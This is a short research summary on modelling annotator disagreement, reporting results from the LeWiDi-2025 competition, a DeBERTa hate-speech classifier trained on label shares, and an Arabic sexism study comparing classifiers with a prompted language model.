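Models can learn about disagreement from annotators' individual labels, which a majority vote discards. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on this problem, has one task on predicting the share of annotators who choose each label and another on predicting which label a particular annotator will choose.

Ni and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small classifier, on 2,000 hate speech posts to predict the share of people who chose each label. On random posts, it reached a variance correlation of 0.554 and a distance of 0.115, better than any language model with or without reasoning. On divided posts, its distance was 0.256, worse than the average for ordinary models that reasoned first. If a team already has several labels for each of a few thousand posts, training a classifier on them is likely to help more than adding reasoning to a prompt.

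Models trained this way still fail to detect many contested texts. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic classifiers on majority labels, on the share of annotators who chose each label, or on each annotator's labels. They gave language models matching prompts, asking for a label, for the number of annotators who would say "sexist", or for one annotator's answer based on eight examples of that person's labels. They did not compare reasoning with direct answers.

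When prompted for a label, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.799 on the combined test set, compared with 0.771 for the better of the classifiers trained on majority labels. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments about gender, including religious advice on modest dress, while the classifiers missed implied sexism. Both the model and the classifiers made more errors on contested comments.

Training on shares brought the classifiers closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither this method nor training on individual annotators reliably identified which comments were contested. A program that always predicts an even split shows the same pattern in its most extreme form. It comes close on every contested comment but is as wrong as possible about how much people agree on the rest.
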